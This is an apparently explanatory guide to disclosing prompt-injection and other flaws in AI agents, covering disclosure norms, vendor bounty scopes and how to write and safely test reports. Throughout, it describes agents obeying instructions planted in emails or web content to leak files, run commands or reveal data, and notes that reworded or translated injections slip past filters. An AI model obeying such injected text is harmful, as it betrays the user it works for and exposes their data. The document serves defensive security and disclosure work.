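# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI agents: reporting to vendors, releasing proof-of-concept material, and citing primary sources

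## How vulnerability disclosure works, and what is different about AI agents

Vulnerability disclosure is how someone who finds a security flaw in a product tells others about it, usually starting with the company that makes the product, then its users, and finally the public. Security researchers and software companies developed the current customs over several decades, mostly for programs such as browsers and operating systems, and now apply them to AI agents as well. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read outside content and take actions such as running commands or sending messages. An attacker can turn an agent against its user by writing text that the agent will read. Whoever finds such a flaw must decide whom to tell, when to publish, and how much of the working attack to show. Someone who finds a browser flaw faces the same decisions, but some of the facts behind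 the usual answers are different for agents.

### An assistant reads an email

In an assistant that manages a person's mailbox, for example, the model receives text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It fetches the mail, passes it to the model, grants or withholds permissions, and handles the output. To act, the model writes a short structured request called a tool call, such as "send this message to that address", and the harness carries it out or refuses it.

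A user asks an AI agent to summarize the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, asks any assistant reading it to end its summary with a remark about penguins, and the agent does so. The stranger didn't have to steal a password or break into a server, because the model followed the instruction in the email as it would follow one from the user. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. This example is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker placed the text in content the agent read instead of prompting the agent directly.

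This happens because the user's request and the stranger's email reach the language model as one run of text. Training makes the model tend to obey the user and only summarise the email, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The penguin example is harmless, but in a real case the harm depends largely on the harness. If the harness lets the model send mail or open files without asking the user, a sentence in a stranger's email can trigger those actions too. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that a user uses to get a model to break its own content rules, and it need not involve an attack on anybody else.

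The usual definition of a vulnerability covers the penguin email. The European edition of international standard 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines a vulnerability as behaviour of a product or service that breaks an explicit or implicit security policy. Few people who use an assistant have written down that strangers may not give it orders, but nearly all of them assume it. Vendors, the companies or projects that make the affected products, differ in how many such reports they accept.

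### Three disclosure practices

A finder can report to the vendor privately and never publish. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors, describes the motives in *Disclosure Choices*. Some finders hope that silence will keep attackers from learning about a flaw they had not noticed, and some vendors want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. But users can't defend themselves against a flaw they don't know about, and outsiders can't check whether the vendor acted. Some vendors warn their customers in confidence, which works if they can reach every customer, but for widely used or open-source software they mostly can't.

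In full disclosure, by contrast, the finder publishes everything at once, typically with working attack code and sometimes without telling the vendor first. Finders can use it when a vendor ignores their reports. Supporters argue that it shows users how serious the flaw is, so they can take precautions, press the vendor, or switch to another product. They also argue that it lets other researchers reproduce the result, which a vaguer notice may not. However, attackers can read the details on the same day as everyone else, usually before a fix exists.

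Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes later, at an agreed time or on a stated deadline. The period before publication, called the embargo, gives the vendor a head start over attackers, and the coming publication gives the vendor a reason to use it. The drawback is that users run the product during the embargo without knowing it is unsafe. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain say that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk, since attackers may find the flaw on their own and every additional person who knows of it could leak it. Researchers and vendors still disagree about how long the embargo should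 last.

The debate over whether to publicize security weaknesses is older than computers. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* begins with a locksmith who argued in an 1853 treatise that truthful public discussion of the weaknesses of locks would benefit the public and stimulate invention. In computing, advocates of publication gathered on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that maintained Bugtraq, described it in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* as one of several popular public forums for security information. SC Media's *The Politics of Vulnerabilities*, from about 2002, describes a disagreement between researchers, who claimed that only full public discussion got the necessary information to the people who secure systems, and vendors, who wanted to keep the specifics from those who would misuse them.

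The compromise was first called responsible disclosure. Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* describes a version in which researchers told the vendor privately and released full details only once the vendor had dealt with the flaw. This let the vendor determine the release date, a problem that a stated deadline solves.

CERT/CC had coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988 when it published *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The guide describes giving the vendor some time before publication as established practice for conventional software. CyberScoop placed it alongside guidance from a process convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration and legal guidelines from the Justice Department. ISO/IEC 29147 first appeared in 2014. ISO/IEC (2018) issued the current edition, confirmed it in 2024, and has since marked it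 for revision.

Governments have made parts of the custom mandatory. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires US federal civilian agencies to be able to receive unsolicited reports and to publish a disclosure policy. According to CISA and its partners, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires all suppliers operating in the EU to have such policies.

Coordinated disclosure became the norm because of practitioners' experience, and few measurements support it. CERT/CC acknowledges that data on the outcomes of secrecy are hard to find because the flaws stay hidden. It offers the recommendations in its guide as observations of what has worked, without claiming that they are the proper way. Adoption among AI companies is also uneven. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no disclosure channel at 36% of the 264 AI vendors it examined.

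### The ordinary sequence

For vendors, ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing a remedy. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019), covers what happens inside the company, and the European edition of 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2020) names the phases: preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adapts these phases to include people outside the company. The guide's main roles are the finder, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor, the deployer who runs the product, and sometimes a coordinator who mediates.

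Suppose the penguin email works on an assistant that a company sells. The finder notices the odd summary, repeats the test on their own mailbox and stops once the effect is clear. CISA and its partners want vendors' policies to limit researchers to the least exploitation needed to confirm a flaw.

The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor through the vendor's published contact. If the vendor does not answer, or if the flaw affects several companies, the reporter can involve a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CISA and its partners suggest that vendors respond within a fixed time, for example two to three business days, and keep these reports out of the ordinary customer-support queue, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them.

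Next, the vendor's security staff try to reproduce the attack. Some reports lack the details needed to do this, and others describe a problem the vendor already knows about. Staff confirm the valid reports and rank them by urgency. If a coordinator is involved, it may also do this independently.

The vendor's developers then write a fix. ISO/IEC use the term remediation, which covers changes to code or configuration that either remove a flaw or only mitigate it. Ideally, the vendor lets the reporter test the fix before release, and CERT/CC lists confirming the fix as one of the reporter's tasks.

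Around the time of release, the flaw receives an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list so everyone can refer to it by the same label. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign one. Many vendors are CNAs for their own products, and CISA and its partners consider the vendor best placed to assign the identifier.

The vendor publishes an advisory, a public notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Deployers read it and install the fix. The reporter and the coordinator may also publish their own notices, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims to have the agency, the vendor and the reporter publish at the same time, so that users get one clear account.

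The finder usually then explains how the attack worked in a technical blog post, conference talk or paper. This may include a proof of concept, which is material that demonstrates the flaw, anything from a screen recording to a working attack.

Finally, the editors of public lists, such as vulnerability databases and collections of AI incidents, add an entry. They seldom saw the event themselves. *Position*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, compares nine AI incident databases as they stood in June 2025. Five of them drew on material that was already public, such as research papers and press reports. Such entries can be no better than the documents that the finder, the vendor and the press produced.

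Real cases don't always follow this order. A finder may publish before a fix exists, or a vendor may release a fix without an advisory, and evidence that attackers are already using a flaw is a strong reason to take every step sooner. CERT/CC therefore treats disclosure as a process in which participants keep asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it, until there is nothing more to do and nobody else to tell.

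### Four differences with agents

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to AI. Piao and colleagues describe a view on which little needs to change, because a command that leaks private data exposes a vulnerability, and it hardly matters whether the attacker tricked a database or a language model. Bieringer and colleagues hold that existing reporting methods are bound to fail for AI security. For agents, the first view seems closer to the truth, at least about what counts as a flaw, since the ISO/IEC definition is based on behaviour and does not specify a mechanism. Much of an agent is also ordinary software, and a bug in a harness can go through the sequence above like any other software bug. Difficulties arise where the sequence depends on conditions that language models, or the way companies sell access to them, do not meet.

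An attack on an agent may work only some of the time. A conventional program follows instructions that a person wrote and normally gives the same result for the same input. A language model uses probabilistic rules learned from data, and most products select each next piece of text partly at random. The penguin email may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday although nobody has changed anything, so a vendor who tries it once and gets an ordinary summary has learned little. If an attack succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Ten clean runs after a fix may therefore also be due to luck. Outsiders have even more trouble checking because, as Bieringer and colleagues point out, companies keep their models and data confidential, and it is not straightforward to share or reproduce an AI vulnerability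 without them.

An attacker whose wording is blocked can try another. When a conventional program lacks a check on its input, the gap has a definite place in the code, and adding the check stops every attack that depended on it being missing. Patches for conventional software are sometimes incomplete too, but there is a specific gap to close. With a model, the request for penguins can be reworded, translated into Portuguese or placed inside a story, and a filter that recognises the original may let all of these through. Piao and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model can be "patched" at all. Changes to the harness are more reliable, since an assistant without permission to send mail cannot send any, however the email words the request. A vendor that announces a fix may therefore have blocked one sentence, trained the model to resist many, or removed the ability that made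 them dangerous, and a user cannot tell which from the word "fixed" alone.

The parts of an agent may belong to different parties. One company trains the model, another writes the harness, and a third supplies the connector, the software that links the agent to the mailbox. The deployer, the organisation that configures and runs the agent, decides what the agent may do without asking. ISO/IEC define the vendor as whoever is responsible for remediating the flaw, and with the penguin email each of the four could plausibly say that another is responsible. People may also reach the same model by different routes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, gives the example of Claude, which people use through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told the researchers that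 to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and the route of access, but most of the reporting systems collect only the model's name.

Some weaknesses aren't confined to a particular set of products. CERT/CC once published a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for fitting such models, and its staff then asked whom they were supposed to coordinate with. The inventors of the method had deployed nothing, and nobody had a list of the developers who had deployed these classifiers. Prompt injection is similar in that it exploits something language models have in common, but a particular agent, with its own permissions, generally has an owner who can act.

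Vendors make many fixes on their own servers. According to CERT/CC, providers of hosted services can often get a fix to most customers quickly, whereas fixes to installed software often lag because each deployer has to act. When a hosted agent is fixed, its users may therefore have nothing to install. This is good for safety, but it makes the vulnerability harder to document. An advisory normally states which versions are affected, but users of a hosted agent may never see a version number, and researchers who want to check the finding later can't go back to the old service.

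CISA and its partners ask vendors to avoid silent fixes, which are made without mentioning the flaw. They cite CERT/CC's reason that users are far less likely to install a fix nobody has described to them. That reason doesn't apply when there is nothing to install, but users still need to know whether the flaw exposed them before the repair, and other vendors need to know about an attack that may work on their products too. Many agents combine a harness on the user's laptop with a model on a remote server, so one flaw can require both an update that users must install and a change they will never see.

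## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability, and who should receive it

Before writing to anyone, the person who found the penguin email needs to know what kind of problem it is. A vendor may reject a report that a stranger's text made an agent say something odd, and accept one that it made the agent send away the user's files, although the same weakness in the model is behind both. Several vendors also keep separate channels for security flaws and for safety problems such as jailbreaks. Three questions settle most cases:

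1. Did the attack cross a security boundary, so that someone gained data or actions they were not entitled to?
2. Which layer failed: the model, the harness, the connector or the deployer's settings?
3. Who can change that layer?

### Boundary, layer and owner

A security boundary separates what someone may read or do from what they may not. For example, one boundary separates a user's mailbox from everybody else, and another separates a web page from the commands that run on a laptop. The penguin email let a stranger influence the wording of a summary. That fits the ISO/IEC definition of a vulnerability, but the effect is small, and a vendor could fairly ask what harm it did. The finder can answer by checking, on a test account and within the vendor's limits on testing, whether the same trick makes the assistant send mail or open a file. If it does, the report should focus on that. Even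 an assistant that can only write summaries could tell its user to pay an invoice into a stranger's account. Google offers rewards for flaws that help phishing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

When an agent leaks something, more than one layer has usually failed. Suppose an email gets an assistant to send a file to a stranger. The model treated the email's text as an instruction, and the harness sent the file without asking the user. The connector may have opened the whole file store when the task needed one folder, and the deployer may have switched off an approval prompt. A finder can narrow down which layer is at fault by looking for the single change that would have stopped the harm however the attacker worded the email. Retraining the model rarely meets that standard, but changing the harness often does. Microsoft's (2025)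 account of its defences against indirect prompt injection lists images among the routes by which data has left such systems. When a harness fetches an image from an outside server, the request can carry the user's data, so a harness that fetches no outside images closes that route whatever the email says.

The report should go to whoever can make that change, whether that is the company that trained the model, the vendor of the harness, the connector's maintainers or the deployer. Finders can't always tell whose model a product contains. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors who build on someone else's model either forward the relevant reports or name the AI services they depend on and point researchers to the right policy. Until more vendors do this, the vendor of the product under test is the sensible first recipient, since it knows which model the product uses. If the same text works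 on several companies' products, each company needs its own report. Anthropic asks for this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025.

### What 264 vendors accept

Vendors define what counts as a vulnerability in their published rules, and much of the evidence on those rules comes from a study by Piao and colleagues. They took lists of products in nine AI categories from the market research firm Gartner and grouped the products by company, which gave 264 vendors, from developers of large models to makers of data-science platforms. They excluded firms that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they looked for a disclosure policy in security.txt files, where websites publish their security contacts, on bug bounty platforms, through which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and in ordinary web searches.

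The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy for taking reports but paid nothing, and 21 vendors offered little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Developers of large models did best, with 48% mentioning AI vulnerabilities and only 8% lacking a reporting channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms. The figures for the whole industry are probably worse, because Gartner's lists favour established products and the researchers' preliminary look at smaller vendors suggested they had not yet adopted AI disclosure rules.

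The researchers then drew 422 passages from the policies of the 48 vendors. Two of them separately coded a random sample of 100 and agreed closely. (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, came to 0.816.) The first author coded the rest alone. The policies contained 140 mentions of particular types of AI problem, each either in or out of scope. These are the counts for some of the types:

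| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The paper's text gives two percentages for hallucination, 17% and 14%, and two for harmful output, 45% and 42%. Only 14% (1 in 7) and 45% (10 in 22) match the paper's counts.

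Vendor policies most often put a problem in scope when they define it by the security goal an attacker defeats, such as keeping one customer's data from another. Such problems were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions, compared with 25 of 50 for problems defined by what the model produces, such as harmful output. Someone who finds that an injected email can leak files would therefore do well to title the report "an outsider can read a user's files" and describe prompt injection as the method. This advice is an inference from the wording of policies, since the study did not track how vendors decided actual reports.

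The 264 vendors' policies contained only ten mentions of prompt injection as in scope, so a finder will usually meet a policy with nothing on the subject. Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors in this silent group. A silent vendor may still act on a finding. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had no AI terms in its policy but patched a flaw that let injected text run code through its agent. Forty-nine of the silent vendors used bounty platforms whose report forms offer categories for language-model flaws, so a finder can select one without knowing whether the vendor accepts it. Only seven vendors explicitly excluded AI reports, including Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank, which called its exclusion temporary.

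Vendors gave several reasons for excluding particular AI problems. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact; Asana, for example, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven said the behaviour was expected, five said the result could not be reproduced consistently, and four considered the risk low. Two, including OpenAI, argued that there was nothing they could patch directly.

It is fair for a vendor to ask for evidence of impact, and a finder can provide it by showing what an attacker gains. Poor reproducibility is a weaker reason to reject a finding when the attacker can easily try again. An email that succeeds one time in ten is an unreliable demonstration, but someone who sends it to a thousand users can expect about a hundred successes. The lack of a patch affects the vendor's workload but doesn't reduce the risk to users, and the harness can often be patched even when the model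 can't.

### Current terms at four large vendors

OpenAI has changed its terms the most. In 2023, TechTarget reported that OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and sent them to a separate form. Piao and colleagues, whose data run to August 2025, still counted OpenAI among eight vendors that took AI issues only through a separate channel that paid no rewards. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its Security Bug Bounty. It covers attacks in which an outsider's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material.

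Under these terms, OpenAI treats an injected email that leaks files as a safety report, even though most security staff elsewhere would call it a data breach. A flaw that lets users reach features or data beyond their permissions goes to the Security Bug Bounty. The two teams may reroute reports between them, so a wrong first choice matters little. The 50% threshold is a more serious obstacle. It gives the staff who check reports a workable standard, but the email that succeeds one time in ten falls well short of it. A finder with such a result should still report it and ask for a decision on the harm, whether or not it earns a reward.

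The new programme still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), open from 23 April to 22 June, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions.

Anthropic's bug bounty policy, in the version posted on 7 May 2026, covers vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and directs those reports to a separate email address for model problems. The older *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has a similar exclusion but gives a different address, one for user safety. Neither document mentions prompt injection by name. If an injected instruction makes an agent leak files, the finder should describe how the data got out through the harness and use the security channel. The attack works through the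 model's response, which might seem to exclude it, but the leak also needs a harness that lets the data out, and the bounty policy explicitly covers Anthropic's code.

Under the same policy, a setting can change whether a behavior counts as a vulnerability. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command, and Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass that prompt. It is working on a broader fix, however, and warns that it will probably close reports the fix covers as duplicates. In auto-accept-edits mode, the agent may change any file in its working folder, and other software on the machine may then run what it wrote. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability and holds the user who turned on the mode responsible.

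Google (2023) published its first reward criteria for AI products in October 2023, and for a time it handled many AI issues under a separate programme for abuse. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with a feature that Google wants to keep, so the remedy is to protect the feature against misuse at scale. Finders had trouble with this distinction, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google staff who admitted that the scope had not always been clear.

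On 6 October 2025 Google moved the AI issues from the abuse programme into a single AI Vulnerability Reward Program (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). The most serious of its eight categories covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. SecurityWeek reports top base rewards of $20,000 for such an attack on a flagship product and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Concerns about content go through the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Google revised its bounties again in 2026, but *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes changes for Android and Chrome.

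Microsoft extended its ordinary severity ratings to AI flaws in August 2023 by adding three categories (Microsoft, 2023). One of them, inference manipulation, covers prompt injection and other attacks that change a model's response to a particular request without changing the model itself. To qualify for the Copilot bounty in 2024, a flaw had to be unknown to Microsoft, rated Critical or Important by Microsoft, and reproducible on the latest version. A finder who wants a reward under such terms has to argue that the flaw is severe as well as show that the attack works.

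In all these programmes, "out of scope" means that the vendor will not pay for a report through that channel. Users may still be at risk. Much of the harm that reaches the public also involves safety problems. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 incidents from a public database that involved vendors in their sample. Of these, 41% concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The database relies heavily on press reports, which cover visible harms more often than quiet data leaks, so the true gap may be smaller.

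### Judging by outcome or by mechanism

These differences in scope come from a dispute about what makes something a vulnerability. Some people judge by the outcome and treat leaked data as proof of a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. Others judge by the mechanism and argue that one more demonstration reveals no new flaw, because everyone knows that language models are susceptible to injected text.

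Vendors have good reasons to favor the mechanism view. Microsoft acknowledges that the risk of indirect prompt injection exists whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input, so the company learns nothing from a report that proves only this. Distinct flaws are also hard to count. Google explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it excludes jailbreaks partly because it can't easily tell whether two are the same, and its bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw. Injected text presents much the same problem because anyone can reword it. A vendor that paid for each wording could keep paying indefinitely without making its users safer.

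These are good reasons not to pay for each prompt, but they don't show that a leak is acceptable. Programmers have known for decades that a database may run commands hidden in web form input, an attack called SQL injection, and no competent security team would dismiss a leak of customer records just because SQL injection is well known. SQL injection does have a standard repair, which keeps data apart from commands, and language models have nothing equivalent. That difference supports the mechanism view against a report that only asks the vendor to stop the model from following strangers' instructions. But the leak also required a way to send the stolen file out, and the vendor can often block that even if it can't fix the model.

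The outcome view also has a weakness, because it depends on first deciding who was entitled to what. TecnetOne, a company blog, describes a dispute over Copilot in which a researcher named Russell treated any manipulation of the AI beyond its intended limits as a security concern, while Microsoft looked for a clear violation of a security boundary. Microsoft was applying a strict outcome test. A vendor can also change the result by documenting a danger and making users responsible for it, as Anthropic does with auto-accept-edits. That seems reasonable when the user turned on a mode knowing what it did. It is much harder to defend when the dangerous behaviour is the default, or when the warning is on a page few users will read.

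Google's handling of Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows how the dispute affects finders. After Google released it in November 2025, several researchers reported that injected text could make the agent leak data or run commands. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) recounts that Google dismissed one such report as out of scope, calling the matter expected behaviour or a known issue, and that the finder then published the details. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Google's page for bug hunters listed data leaks and code execution by prompt injection as known issues, which made them ineligible for rewards. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google began documenting these issues publicly only after the reports started arriving.

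If a vendor calls a finding "expected behaviour", no fix is coming, and users need to know about the risk to protect themselves. If it is a "known issue", the vendor accepts that something is wrong and may be repairing it, so the finder has a reason to wait. A finder who receives both answers at once should ask which one the vendor means and whether it plans a fix.

The outcome is generally a better guide than the mechanism to whether a finding is a vulnerability. The mechanism matters afterwards, when deciding which layer to repair and what kind of repair to expect.

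### A jailbreak in one's own session

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session obtains forbidden text but nobody else's data, and affects no other user. This is not a security vulnerability if judged by its outcome, nor if judged by its mechanism, which is a known property of models. That helps to explain why jailbreaking has one of the lowest acceptance rates in Piao and colleagues' counts.

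It can still be a serious safety problem, particularly if the text would help someone make a weapon. The failure is in the model, which the company that trained it can change. Anthropic takes such reports at its separate address, and Google takes them through in-product feedback. OpenAI's rewards depend on whether a suitable campaign is running.

A jailbreak belongs in the security channel if it gives the user more than text, such as the ability to run commands on the vendor's servers or read another customer's conversations, because it has then crossed a security boundary. The vendor can also be the injured party. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts cases in which a model's output reveals proprietary information about its reasoning, although these may involve only the finder's own session.

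### An injected email that leaks files

Here the penguin email's author asks for the user's files instead, and the agent sends them. The stranger now has data they were not entitled to, and the user did nothing unusual. On the outcome view, this is plainly a vulnerability. Someone who judges only by mechanism would have to say the product worked as language models do, which is true but ignores the harm to the user.

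The report should go first to the vendor of the harness, because the vendor can restrict what the agent sends and to whom. If the connector gave the agent access to more files than the user had approved, the connector's maintainers should also receive the report. If the same text works in other products, so should the company that trained the model, because better training may lower the success rate in all of them. OpenAI takes these reports through its Safety Bug Bounty, Google through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, and Anthropic and Microsoft through their security teams.

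If the vendor replies that prompt injection is a known limitation, the finder can accept that point about the model and ask how the files got out. If the vendor can close that route, it has something to fix. If it can't, because the product is meant to send files to new addresses, it can still ask the user to approve each new address, though this makes the product less convenient.

### An agent with excessive permissions

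A company may use an agent-building service to make a customer assistant and give it access to every customer's records, although each customer needs only their own. If an outsider can get someone else's record by asking for it, the deployed agent is vulnerable because it leaks data. But the agent-building service may have worked exactly as the company configured it.

Two demonstrations on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building agents, come close to this case. The security company Zenity built a replica of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with the service, and sent it an email containing an injected instruction. The replica replied to the attacker with customer data, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how the company's researchers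 used a simple injection to make an agent built without any programming reveal credit card data and book a trip for $0. Both companies sell security products and have an interest in alarming results. Zenity also tested a replica, so its result shows that an agent of this design can leak data, but not that McKinsey's own agent did.

The outcome view shows that customers are at risk in such a case, but not whose flaw it is. That depends on who made the choice that allowed the leak. If the deployer gave the agent more access than its task required, the report should go to the deployer, who can withdraw the access the same day. If the service grants broad access by default, or offers no way to limit an agent to one customer's records, every deployer has the same problem, and the service's vendor needs a report too. A finder outside the company often can't see the settings, so can't tell which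 is true. It then makes sense to write to the deployer first, since its customers are exposed, and to ask whether the access was its own choice or the service's default.

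## Writing the report, reproducing the attack and testing the fix

The vendor's staff will try a reported attack on their own copy of the product. An attack on an agent may work only some of the time, so they may see nothing happen even though the flaw is real. To write a report they can act on, the finder has to describe the test in enough detail for them to repeat it and state how often they should expect the attack to succeed.

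### What to record

A normal bug report names the product and version, lists the steps and describes the result. For an agent, the finder also has to record what the agent had permission to do and how the attacker's text reached it. Suppose the finder puts a dummy file in a test account, sends that account an email with an injected instruction, and asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant sends the file out in 13 of 20 attempts. The table lists what the finder should record, next to the fields in FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues propose.

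| What to record | Example | Field in FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Product, model and version | Mail assistant on the vendor's website, with the model named in its settings | Required |
| Harness version | Build number of the assistant | None listed |
| Date and time of the tests | 14 September, 09:00 to 11:30 UTC | Timestamp required |
| Settings | All defaults; no approval prompt before sending mail | None listed |
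| Permissions | Read all mail and files, send mail to anyone | None listed |
| Route of the untrusted text | Body of an email from an outside address | Partly, as the attacker's access |
| Trials and successes | 20 trials, 13 successes | Optional |
| Session identifiers | One for each trial | Optional |
| Consequence shown | The dummy file arrived at the attacker's address | Required, as a description and an impact category |

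Versions are easiest to record for open-source software. In *Claude Code Action Bug*, Sood identifies the product tested by its version number, v1.0.185, and by its commit, the label for one exact state of the source code, so anyone can retrieve that code and check the finding. Users of hosted agents often see no build number, so the best substitute is the date and time, which the vendor can use to look up what it was running. Session identifiers also help, because the vendor's staff can use them to find logs of the attack. Several developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted these identifiers, preferably through an automatically generated link.

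The finder should note which settings are defaults, since a vendor may hold the user responsible for any the user changed. The finder should decide what counts as a successful attack before running the trials. If the assistant tries to send the file and an approval prompt stops it, the attack got past the model but not the harness, so the finder should count those trials separately.

The attack's consequence can change how a vendor classifies the report. In its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic treats flaws in its GitHub Actions (automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub) as "non-core" unless the finder shows that they affect a core asset. The company also wants one vulnerability per report, except where a finder must combine several to demonstrate impact. Attacks on agents usually combine several. In the example, the assistant obeyed a stranger, opened a file it didn't need and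 sent the file without asking. These steps belong in one report, which should describe each separately because the vendor could stop the attack at any of them.

### FLARE-AI and the forms it would connect

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI because existing reporting forms have little in common. Among the 12 systems they surveyed, OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Adding fields helps staff sort reports faster but makes people less likely to submit them. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect those competitors' systems. Someone who finds an email attack that works on three assistants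 may therefore have to fill in three different forms.

Organisations that receive reports told the researchers that, to decide what to handle first, they need to know whether the finder has already published or soon will. But only the forms from CERT/CC and Google had a field for this. A finder using any other form should put any past or planned publication in the description.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing or submitting the material as evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which further fields appear. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

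The reporter can then download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and incident databases. The system sends the report to each chosen recipient in a structured format that their software can read, and converts it to suit their different categories, which addresses the problem of the three forms.

The design draws on consultations with 49 experts at 32 organisations, most of them in North America and Europe. Some were security researchers who tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't tell which model a product uses. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form produces more reports or quicker repairs, which they list as future work. They also acknowledge that a central system for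 unpatched flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason to let reporters keep the only copy.

For agents, the form's main weakness is that it lists no fields for permissions, settings or the harness. A reporter can describe these under the steps to reproduce, but software can't easily compare free text across reports. The security researchers warned that long forms put people off, so the form should not add nine more compulsory questions. FLARE-AI already shows some fields only when they are relevant, and it could ask about permissions only when the product has tools. Until then, a reporter can use FLARE-AI to reach several recipients and attach the missing details as a file.

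### Keeping the test harmless

The finder can run all 20 trials without touching anybody else's data by using two of their own accounts, one as the victim and one as the attacker. They plant a secret in the victim's account, such as a file containing a long random string. If the string turns up in the attacker's account, the finder has proved the leak without exposing anything valuable. A random string also helps distinguish a real leak from an invented one, because a language model can make up a realistic password but has almost no chance of making up the same 30 random characters.

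Anthropic's rules show why the secret should be a dummy. They forbid researchers to attack other people's accounts, to exploit a flaw further than the proof requires, or to extract and keep any data. Demonstrating a leak with real customer records would break at least one of these rules. Researchers who come across real data by accident must mention it in the report. Anthropic also has researchers register test accounts with an address from HackerOne, the bounty platform that hosts its programme, and add their HackerOne name to their web requests, which helps its staff tell tests from attacks.

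These limits are harder to keep than in ordinary testing because an agent may go further than the finder intended. An assistant told to forward one file may forward a whole folder, or write to everyone in the address book. The test account should hold no real contacts or documents, and the finder should disconnect every tool that the test doesn't need. A flaw in a public software project's workflow is safer to test on a private copy with the same configuration. Once the dummy file has leaked, the finder doesn't need to try other folders, because the vendor can see from the list of permissions what else the agent could reach.

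### Safe harbour and its conditions

Even a careful test can break anti-hacking laws or a product's terms of use. Many vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules.

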